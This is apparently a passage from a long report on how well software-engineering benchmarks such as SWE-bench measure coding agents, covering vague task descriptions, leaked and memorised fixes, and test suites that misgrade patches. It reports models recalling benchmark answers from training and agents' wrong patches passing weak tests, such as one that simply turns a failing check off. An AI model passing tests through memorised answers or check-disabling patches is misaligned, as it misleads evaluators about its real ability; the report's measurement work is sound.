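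The casual wording had little effect. When the researchers changed the style but kept all the information, none of the four models in this follow-up showed a significant change. Leaving out the reproduction steps and the environment also made little difference. Removing the desired behaviour from bug reports, however, lowered the success rate by another 8 points on average. For feature requests, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature, though its effect was smaller and varied more between models.

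The result probably doesn't carry over directly to the best current models. Kim and colleagues left out the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a user wants. The loss is also hard to interpret because the hidden tests still check for the behaviour in the original issue. A model that chose a different but sensible behaviour would fail, whereas a real user could correct it in the next message. Some of the 6.4 points may therefore come from guesses that a human engineer would also have got wrong.

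Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages each, keeping all the information, and gave the messages to the agent one at a time. This roughly doubled the cost. The success rate rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than it varied between runs. With three runs per condition and no significance tests, the pilot can't rule out a small effect. Together with the RealSWE results, it suggests that agents cope reasonably well when requirements arrive late but less well when they are missing, although the two teams tested different models.

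In both experiments the researchers fixed the messages in advance, so an agent had nobody to ask. *SWE-Clar* (2026) partly addresses this with 100 tasks in which an agent questions a simulated client about incomplete requirements and then builds the software from scratch. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements and Claude Fable 5.1 met 86.7%, but the share of tasks in which each model met every requirement was lower.

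### Other languages, visual bugs and other kinds of work

Several newer benchmarks widen the sample. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, including C, Java, PHP and Rust. Kabir, who developed it with the SWE-bench team, used the same collection method and acknowledges that it again selected small fixes, with a median of 10 changed lines. In the first test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% on Verified. Kabir takes this as a sign that models are better at Python than at other languages, but without difficulty ratings it is hard to be sure. The model did best in Rust, at 58%, even though the Rust fixes were longer than average, and worst in C and C++, at 29%.

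Unfamiliar projects, like unfamiliar languages, can lower scores. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent solved 22.96% of new tasks from the original SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, even though the other repositories were smaller and generally simpler.

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) covers bugs that people can see. It has 619 tasks (the SWE-bench website now lists 480) from 17 JavaScript libraries for building things such as web pages, maps and diagrams. For example, a user might report a badly drawn chart and attach a screenshot. Reviewers judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks whose issues included them. For 69 tasks, the tests render a page and compare it with a reference picture pixel by pixel. The tasks are also somewhat larger, with 44% rated as taking over an hour.

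The best agent in 2024 solved 12% of these tasks, when the record on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, was 43%. Part of the difference came from the scaffolds. Yang and colleagues found that several leading ones relied on tools that could only read Python. One of them, Agentless, solved none of the development tasks until the team wrote it a new JavaScript parser and changed its prompts. Some of the success on the original benchmark evidently came from scaffolds built for Python projects and didn't carry over to these tasks.

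Both of these benchmarks still consist of issues to resolve. SWE-Atlas instead has 124 questions about codebases, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks, all written by professional engineers (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, *SWE Atlas*, 2026). In one question, the agent has to explain why SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. A full answer requires running the application and observing what happens. GPT-5.4 set up a database and reproduced the fault, but it failed the task because it never tried the case where no contact matches the address.

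For the test-writing tasks, the agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail when the graders replace the relevant part with a stub that does nothing. A language model also checks every submission against a list of criteria. In May 2026 the top scores were 43.5% for GPT-5.4 and 41.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, each with its own company's scaffold. *AgentRadio* (2026) reports that models scoring above 80% on SWE-bench answer only about 35% of the SWE-Atlas code questions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in skill, because an answer fails if it misses one of about ten points.

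The refactoring results are easier to interpret because Raghavendra and colleagues graded the same work in two ways. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks on the software tests alone, but the share that met the required quality criteria was some 15 to 40 points lower. Agents often left the work unfinished in ways that a benchmark graded only by tests would miss, for instance by moving duplicated code to a shared place without deleting the old copies.

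### What remains untested, and what a narrow sample can show

Planning and code review remain largely untested because, according to Slinko and colleagues, it is unclear how a program could check the answers. Tests can check a bug fix, but two good engineers may disagree about a plan. Maintenance over months or years is also missing. Berndt and colleagues would like benchmarks to measure what prolonged use of an agent does to a codebase, which is not possible with a test that ends after a single patch.

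Larger changes are beginning to get more attention. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes tasks built from real sessions between developers and agents. Agents attempted 239 tasks 36 times each and never solved 61 of them. The reference solutions to these 61 changed a median of 11 files, compared with a median of 7 for the tasks solved at least once. The average in the original SWE-bench was 1.7 files.

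SWE-bench still tests a real, nontrivial skill. Brand and Denain, like the designers, value the realism of the tasks. They reject the complaint that some issues give away the solution by suggesting a fix, as the Django username ticket did. Many projects ask for such suggestions, so an engineer would have them too. Bug fixing was also the largest category of the JetBrains messages, though it made up only about a quarter of them.

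A very high score also makes the uneven mix of tasks matter less. A model that scored 60% could have failed every task rated at over an hour. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 30 of the 45 in that group and more than half of the 40 or so tasks from the five smallest projects. Scores have now reached the level that Brand and Denain said would be strong evidence that models can make small and medium repairs unaided, which they thought would free engineers to concentrate on design and new features. But their argument assumes that the models worked out the repairs themselves, and they thought there was a high risk that models had already seen the code and the issues in training.

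## How answers leak in from public sources

Every SWE-bench task was solved in public before it became a test. The fix is in the project's GitHub history, and release notes may also describe it. AI developers train models on large collections of public code, and Brand and Denain mention two open datasets, The Stack and SWE-Fixer, that contain GitHub issues and pull requests.

Benchmark designers can put a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, in their files so that AI developers can filter those files out of training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting published test sets. Both measures help keep out copies of the benchmark, but neither keeps out Django's own repository, which contains the same fixes without a canary string.

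Models can also get answers outside training. Some issues state the fix, so a model can use it without having seen it before. An agent may also find the answer while it works, for instance on a code-hosting site or in files left on the test machine, unless evaluators block access. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

A model trained on public code may remember a particular fix, or it may be familiar with the project more generally. Remembering the fix doesn't help with a new bug. Familiarity is a real skill, which a long-time Django developer also has, but it doesn't help a company whose code the model has never seen. Most methods of detecting leakage pick up both, which makes their results hard to interpret.

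### Fixes stated in the issue

For *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024), three researchers read the issue reports for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark, to look for solutions. They found the solution stated directly in the issue description or GitHub discussion for 37 of Verified's 500 tasks and 18 of Lite's 300. The model may see fewer of these solutions, because SWE-bench supplies the issue's title and text but not the discussion.

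The same paper reports that the score of an agent running GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 10.0% on Verified when the researchers discounted all its suspicious fixes. But those fixes include wrong patches that passed weak tests, as well as fixes for tasks whose solutions had leaked. Even if the agent had solved all 37 leaked tasks only because of the leaks, leaks would account for 7.4 of the 12.4 points lost.

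Brand and Denain consider suggested fixes a normal part of bug reports, but accept that they matter when interpreting a score. An agent that turns Grosse's proposed pattern for Django usernames into a working patch has done routine maintenance work, but it hasn't had to diagnose anything. Brand and Denain's defence is also weaker for the requests people type to coding agents, which Kim and colleagues found rarely contain much beyond the problem itself.

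Hints are harder to defend when the benchmark's own staff wrote them, as in SWE-bench Pro, which uses rewritten task descriptions. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 22 of its 731 public tasks because the instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. One task's instructions identified the function and the error-handling block to change. The corrected version specifies only which error the program should raise. Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a giveaway, and the engineers rejected similar complaints about another 26 tasks.

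### What a model can recall

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The codebase it was working in predated the change, so the name almost certainly came from its training.

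OpenAI then searched systematically for recall by having GPT-5 prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to extract task-specific details, and could change its approach after each answer or write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts, and OpenAI staff reviewed the examples the company published.

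All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the gold patch for the Django username bug, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library. From only a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the fix had added to Django's login code.

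This is very good evidence of exposure, since nobody could work out line numbers from an ID, but much weaker evidence that the score is wrong. Grosse's ticket already contained most of the username fix, so a competent model would probably have solved that task without recalling it. A model may also fail to recite a fix but recognise it once it sees the surrounding code, so a failed probe doesn't rule out exposure. OpenAI published examples but didn't count the tasks each model recalled. It also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and these may behave differently from the record-setting models.

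In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces, ordered from vague to specific, and revealed them one round at a time to a model that couldn't see the code. After each round, human experts checked whether the model's answer contained correct details that weren't yet in the prompt. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and recalled actual patch lines or test details in more than 18%.

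The 18% is the more convincing figure. As a model that knows Django well sees more of the issue, it could infer which file is at fault or how to fix it without having seen this particular fix. Exact code is usually harder to infer. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the code just before the faulty lines and asked them to continue it. For between 11.7% and 31.6% of Verified tasks, depending on the model, at least one continuation matched the corrected code exactly. But Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, counted 161 Verified tasks whose fix changes only one or two lines, and a good programmer will sometimes guess a line exactly.

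Even a perfect count of remembered fixes wouldn't give the size of the inflation. Suppose a model remembers the fix for a share m of the tasks, passes a share p₁ of those, and would have passed a share p₀ of them without the memory. Its score is then too high by

m × (p₁ − p₀)

Recall probes estimate m, the share of tasks whose fixes the model remembers. To find p₀, the share of those tasks it would have passed anyway, an evaluator would need a copy of the model that had never seen the fixes. If m is 18% and the model passes every task it remembers, this inflates its score by 1.8 points if p₀ is 90% and by 12.6 points if p₀ is 30%.

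The 31 near-impossible tasks are informative because p₀ should be close to zero for them. They make up 6.2% of Verified, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, its score was at least 6.2 points too high. Whether it did is very uncertain, because OpenAI published a reasoning trace for only one of the tasks and accepts that a model may sometimes guess an unstated name correctly.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

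Liang, Garg and Moghaddam also gave ten models the issue text and the name of the repository, with no access to its files, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 76% of Verified tasks, and it still got 70% right when the researchers left out issues containing a file path or an import statement. On similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, the best accuracy was about 53%.

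A model might guess the right file because it remembers the bug and its fix, or because it knows how Django arranges its files, as a Django developer does. Liang and colleagues chose the other projects to control for this kind of knowledge, since they are also popular and have been public for years. The control works only if their files are as easy to guess as those in Verified. Verified's may well be easier, because it contains only issues that human reviewers found clear, and nearly half of them come from Django, which has a regular layout.

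A model can often identify a faulty file from its name alone. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained two versions of a model to pick the faulty file from 100 candidates. One saw each file's name and up to 50 lines of its code, and the other saw only the name. On SWE-bench Lite, the version with code ranked a correct file first 57.0% of the time, and the name-only version did so 55.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless labels, accuracy fell to 39.7% for the version with code and 0.3% for the name-only version.

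Unlike these models, those in the earlier experiment had no list to choose from, so they had to produce the names from memory or by guessing. But someone who knows a project's layout could often name the right file by matching words in the bug report to file names, without remembering any of the fixes. The file test is therefore good evidence of familiarity with the SWE-bench projects, but only suggestive evidence that models have memorized the answers.

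### Tasks newer than the model

A model's training data can't include fixes written after its cutoff date. If the model's pass rate is lower on tasks from after that date than on otherwise similar older tasks, leakage is the likely reason. Two benchmarks collect new tasks for this purpose. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a continuous supply of new GitHub tasks, on which every model runs with the same minimal scaffold and prompts. SWE-bench-Live, from *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, also keeps adding tasks. Its 2025 release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

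Scores on fresh tasks tend to be much lower. With one scaffold, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified tasks but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. Leakage doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI's human review had removed many unclear or unfair tasks from Verified, and fresh tasks collected automatically may well include more of these.

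For a fairer comparison, Liang and colleagues kept the projects the same, collecting 217 more recent issues from the SWE-bench repositories. They deleted the functions that each fix had changed, showed models the issue and the rest of the file, and asked them to write the missing functions. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the human version (a token is a word or a fragment of code). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues, the latter about the same as on an unrelated refactoring benchmark.

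This suggests that models have memorized the benchmark's own fixes, in addition to being generally familiar with the projects. But the comparison measures how closely a patch resembles the human code, not whether the patch works. Also, although most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench was assembled, some may still predate the end of a model's training data.

Some evidence counts against contamination. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if contamination explained why the leading systems solve the same tasks, those systems should solve older tasks more often. They found no detectable link between a task's year and how often the top ten entries on the Verified leaderboard solved it (a correlation of −0.07, with an interval that includes zero). However, every Verified task dates from before SWE-bench's release in October 2023, so the leading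 models of 2025 could have seen all of them. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that models remember the oldest fixes best, but it can't show whether performance changes at the training cutoff. Brand and Denain note that the SWE-bench Multimodal team found better results on issues from after a model's cutoff, but they caution that the sample was too small to rely on and that the newer issues may have been easier.

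### Familiar tasks in disguise

Another approach is to change how a task looks while keeping the bug. Chen, Yang and colleagues reworded the issues and renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the definitions in the files that the human fix had changed, and rewrote some of the code there without changing its behavior. The agent worked in this altered version, and a program translated its patch back so the original tests could grade it.

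Scores on Verified fell from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell furthest, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue alone barely changed scores. New names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the three models tested separately.

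Odd names could slow anyone down, including an engineer who had never seen Django. To check, the researchers also disguised the 110 newer SWE-rebench tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. This is some evidence that the names alone don't lower scores, but it is weak because it comes from one model that solved only about 19 of the tasks. If the disguise had reduced its score by about a quarter, as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a loss of that size.

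The agents' behaviour suggests that losing their knowledge of the project affected them more than losing their memory of the fixes. The two models analysed in detail spent more than 80% of their extra steps finding their way around the code. On one Django task, the agent took 37 steps in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. So the drop of 6 to 14 points partly reflects the loss of a legitimate skill. The disguise may also leave some memory of the fixes intact, because the issue still describes the same bug and a model might recognise it despite the new wording.

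### Private code

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to prevent leakage. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and are divided into three sets. Companies usually report results on the public set, which has 731 tasks. A held-out set of 858 tasks comes from other open-source projects, and a commercial set of 276 comes from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from startups.

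The projects in the public and held-out sets have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. The tasks are also much bigger than those in SWE-bench Verified, with an average fix of 107 lines across 4.1 files.

A licence is only a deterrent, since the code is still on public websites. In February 2026, OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro than on Verified. No model could recite a complete gold patch, though a 107-line patch is harder to recite than a two-line one. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that by April, OpenAI was attaching a note to its GPT-5.5 score on Pro's public set, saying that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

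The held-out set resembles the public set, but its tasks are secret, so a model that did much better on the public set would probably have benefited from exposure to the benchmark itself. However, Scale Labs says on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that it won't publish held-out results on its public leaderboards. A good held-out score also wouldn't rule out leakage, because the underlying code is public even though the choice of tasks isn't.

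Scale publishes results for the commercial set, and models do worse on it. The first two rows of the table come from Scale's 2025 account. The commercial scores for the newer models come from a copy of Scale's leaderboard made in September 2026 by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
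| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |

People also cite larger differences than these, but some come from runs that aren't comparable. For example, GPT-5's public score is about 23% in Scale's original account and 41.8% on its later leaderboard, probably because the settings differed. Comparing 41.8% with the commercial score of 14.9% would make the drop look three times as big.

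Scale interprets the drop as showing that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. The drop alone can't show how much of it is due to leakage. Startup code may have less documentation, stranger conventions or harder bugs, so a model with no memory of either set might still do worse on it. To separate leakage from difficulty, engineers who know none of the projects could attempt tasks from both sets. If their success rate fell as much as the models' did, difficulty would be enough to explain the drop.

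The two newer models kept 73% and 84% of their public score on the commercial set, compared with 65% and 78% for the older two. If much of the recent progress came from growing exposure to the public set, we would expect newer models to keep less. Four models with wide margins of error are too few to settle this, but there is no sign in these results that the problem is getting worse. Commercial scores have also roughly tripled since 2025, and it's hard to see how leaked public fixes could have caused that.

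Real-SWE goes further toward private work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks based on production code licensed from companies. In one, the agent must fix a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. The corrected service must handle businesses with different tax arrangements, look up rates from an outside service, exempt certain customers and report each settled sale. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%.

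Dan and colleagues measured 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the repaired public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, with access to code-hosting sites blocked. The 60-point difference from Real-SWE isn't good evidence of memorization, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Real-SWE tasks often involve several services, and Specific Labs calls its own instructions slightly underspecified, while SWE-bench Pro lists its requirements in detail. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten points. Whatever the reason for the difference, Real-SWE is evidence that success on public benchmarks doesn't automatically carry over to a company's own code.

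### Developers' own checks

AI companies can search their own training data and test their own models for recall, which outsiders mostly can't, and some now mention the results. Ganhotra quotes a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic says that its memorization screens "flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Ganhotra objects that companies still quote the headline numbers, and wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score for any cleaner subset.

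For the strongest models, a second score that excludes flagged tasks may be close to the full score. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of Verified's 500 tasks. Suppose a screen flagged 65% of the tasks, the share for which Chen, Yang and colleagues found signs of leakage in other models, and Claude Opus 5 had solved all of those. It would still have solved 160 of the remaining 175, or 91%. A screen would have to flag 425 tasks to bring the score on the rest down to 80%.

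Doing well on the unflagged tasks doesn't prove that a model could have solved the flagged ones unaided, because the flagged ones may be harder. Screening for memorised answers also misses fixes that a model can use but not recite, so some unflagged tasks may have leaked too. Removing flagged tasks is more useful for comparing two models, since it can show whether the newer one's lead depends on tasks it may have memorised.

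### Questions, answers and pictures in MMMU

An MMMU question has more parts that can leak. A website might reproduce the question and answer but not the picture, and a model trained on that page could answer without looking at the picture. A medical image might appear in a textbook next to its diagnosis, so a model could recognise the image without interpreting it. Or the complete question, with its picture, might turn up in a model's image training data.

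Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, distinguish text-only leakage from leakage of text and image together. In multiple-choice tests, they look for leakage by shuffling the options so that the right answer's letter changes. A model that understands the question should score about the same, while one that has memorised the original order may score worse.

To test whether shuffling the answer options can reveal leaked questions, researchers leaked some on purpose. They trained a small model called LLaVA several times, adding 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at different points in training. Without the leaked questions, the model scored about 61% whether or not the options were shuffled. With them, it scored between 69% and 72% with the options in their original order, and between 67% and 68% after shuffling.

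The leak raised the score by about nine points, and shuffling the answer choices removed only about three of them, so the model had evidently learned more than the position of the right answer. Shuffling can reveal a leak, but it badly understates the effect, and a small drop doesn't guarantee that the score is free of leakage. A drop can also have other causes, such as a model's preference for a particular letter.

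In tests by Song and colleagues, shuffling lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions, where most models' scores hardly changed. The researchers also traced some of the leakage to the text-only stage of training, before a model has seen any pictures, so a developer who checks only the image data would miss it.

MMMU's questions come from textbooks, lecture notes and websites, so they could plausibly have leaked through all of these routes. But MMMU wasn't among the five benchmarks in the study, so the experiment doesn't show how many of its questions leaked or how much they raised any model's score. The evidence of contamination is much stronger for SWE-bench Verified, where models have reproduced the answers from memory.

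## How test suites misgrade patches

Even when no answer has leaked, a SWE-bench score depends on tests that developers wrote for another purpose. A developer who fixes a bug usually writes the tests with the finished fix at hand, to confirm that it works and to detect any later change that undoes it. The tests don't have to catch every mistake, because another maintainer reads the code before merging it. SWE-bench uses the same tests to grade patches that the developer never saw, without anyone reading them.

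A correct patch can therefore fail, and a wrong one can pass.

### Correct patches that fail

A test is overly strict if it rejects a working patch over a detail that the task never specified. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a Python code checker that includes pyreverse, a program that draws class diagrams. In the issue pylint-4551, a user wanted pyreverse to read type hints, the labels that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change added a function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch draws the right diagram but has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

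A test can also be too strict about the value a fix returns. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. The test accepts only a fix that returns the exact text "0-0-0" for such a date. The issue doesn't specify what to return, and the field already returns other invalid dates unchanged. A patch that also returned the enormous date unchanged would stop the crash but fail the test.

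In other tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. In the algebra system SymPy, the function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function missed it. The pull request behind the task sympy-18199 fixed this problem and two others that users had reported separately. SWE-bench Verified gives the model only the report about the missing zero but grades the patch with the tests for all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

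Other sets of tasks have such gaps too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of the Agentless scaffold inspected SWE-bench Lite and judged that 10% of its 300 issues lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string. Collecting newer tasks doesn't help if the tests still come from pull requests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task from SWE-rebench, a collection of fresh GitHub issues, in which a program's help text omitted one option. An AI judge added the option to the printed text and checked that it appeared. The patch scored zero because the test checks the text the function returns, and the patched function only printed it.

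### Wrong patches that pass

Incorrect patches can pass tests that have low coverage. Seaborn, a plotting library, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The task seaborn-3010 requires this function to handle missing values, but the test only uses data in which both x and y have them. A patch by an IBM agent removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passed the test, although it fails when only x has a missing value.

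Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this case by having GPT-4o write extra tests. They ran each new test on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had already passed, and two of the researchers examined the cases where the results differed. They identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Of the 584 agents' patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong. The researchers also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. For example, when a log entry ran over two lines, the program could record a comment as the name of a test. Correcting both problems exposed 169 wrong patches, but these were spread over 45 leaderboard entries, so no single score changed much. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%.

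SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran all the project's test files, except tests of coding style, on three agents' passing patches. On average, 7.8% of the patches broke something that the gold patch didn't, and counting these as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. This fault would be easy to fix, since the tests already exist.

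They then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. For each agent patch, a language model tried to write a test that the gold patch would pass and the agent's would fail, or the reverse. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. One of these was for a SymPy bug in which creating an ordinary point under a certain setting raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The human developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent turned the check off whenever that setting was in use, which removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

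A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 such patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project specified the correct behavior. With one of those 51 patches, a saved Matplotlib figure loses its link to the drawing window when reloaded. The human fix preserves the link, but nobody had asked for that.

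The researchers extrapolated from the clear errors to estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If every patch that behaved differently were wrong, scores would fall by 17.3 points. Most of the gap between 6.4 and 17.3 points comes from issues too vague to show which behavior is right, and better tests alone wouldn't narrow it.

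*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate. They used a language model to write tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that could pass the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and all 30 agents changed rank.

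It is less certain that all the rejected patches were wrong. The paper's main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The original test used a text password. The new test also uses a non-text password, such as a whole number, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the password to text first. The paper treats the conversion as part of a correct fix, but its summary of the task doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably object that the new test adds its own unstated requirement.

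The researchers checked all 500 strengthened test suites by hand for this problem and corrected the 53 that were tied to details of the gold patch. Leaving those 53 tasks out still gives 1,683 rejected patches and an average drop of 11.2 points, compared with 14.6 in the main result. Even so, they assigned a type of error to all 100 rejected patches they analysed, while Wang and colleagues couldn't reach a decision on two-thirds of theirs. The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that the SWE-ABS team was readier to treat the human fix as the standard. Its 20% figure is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

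### How many Verified tasks have faulty tests

OpenAI's 2024 review was meant to remove unfair tests, and Brand and Denain thought in 2025 that it had mostly succeeded. They estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in Verified were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, and checked 40 of them for unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. Applying the rate also to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

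In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much higher rate after auditing the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem an engineer reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. Overly strict tests affected 35.5%, unstated requirements 18.8%, and other problems 5.1%.

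That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the engineers' verdicts are right, this figure is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Some of those could also have tests that reject correct patches, even though o3 usually passed them.

The two estimates differ mainly because the reviewers found faults at different rates, 35% for Brand and Denain and 59% for OpenAI. The number of tasks considered matters less. Brand and Denain's upper figure of 10% means about 50 faulty tasks, which at a rate of 35% would come from about 143 difficult tasks, close to OpenAI's 138. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in rates, because even with a sample of only 40, the usual 95% interval around 35% runs from about 22% to 50%. The choice of tasks doesn't explain it either, since Brand and Denain sampled tasks that all five entries had failed, and these should contain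 more faults than tasks that o3 sometimes solved.

OpenAI had more reviewers for each task and many more failed attempts to learn from, which may have helped it notice correct patches that the tests rejected. But Brand and Denain weren't lenient. They counted one task as faulty because its issue mentions negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes. One of their reasons for confidence looks weak in hindsight. They argued that maintainers had vetted every sample by merging the fix, but while a merge is evidence that the fix was good, it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different correct fix.

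Aggarwal and Hu's estimate is higher still, at 117 tasks, or 23% of Verified. They gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the human fix. A task counted as faulty only if both models predicted that some reasonable correct patches would fail the tests. On tasks where earlier evidence was clear, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The top 30 leaderboard entries solved on average 31% of the 117 flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

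That gap could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. To find out, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests wherever they went beyond the description. The human fix and the patches that had passed before still had to pass, and the unrepaired code still had to fail. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behavior, 61% passed when regraded.

Looser tests pass more patches whether or not the original tests were unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu also loosened tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some patches in the 61% are probably wrong too. One loosened Pylint test accepts any absolute path that contains the tool's name, including `/tmp/pylint`, which isn't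 a valid answer. Counting every patch that changed from fail to pass as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the 30 entries, which Aggarwal and Hu call an upper bound.

For 2025 agents, strict tests could lower scores by up to 12 points by rejecting correct patches, while weak tests raised them by perhaps 6 to 15 points by accepting incorrect ones. The two errors may partly cancel in the overall score, but they affect different tasks and agents. Loosening the tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 entries, and strengthening them changed the rank of all 30.

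### Passing a test that should be impossible to pass

If no model could pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, the highest possible score on Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, or about 405 tasks. The leading model would have been about 13 tasks short of the maximum, so an apparent stall in progress would have been expected.

Claude Opus 5 later exceeded this limit by solving 485 tasks. Even if all 15 of its failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed the other 67. OpenAI had described these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". Either many of them weren't impossible, or the model had information that the task description didn't supply.

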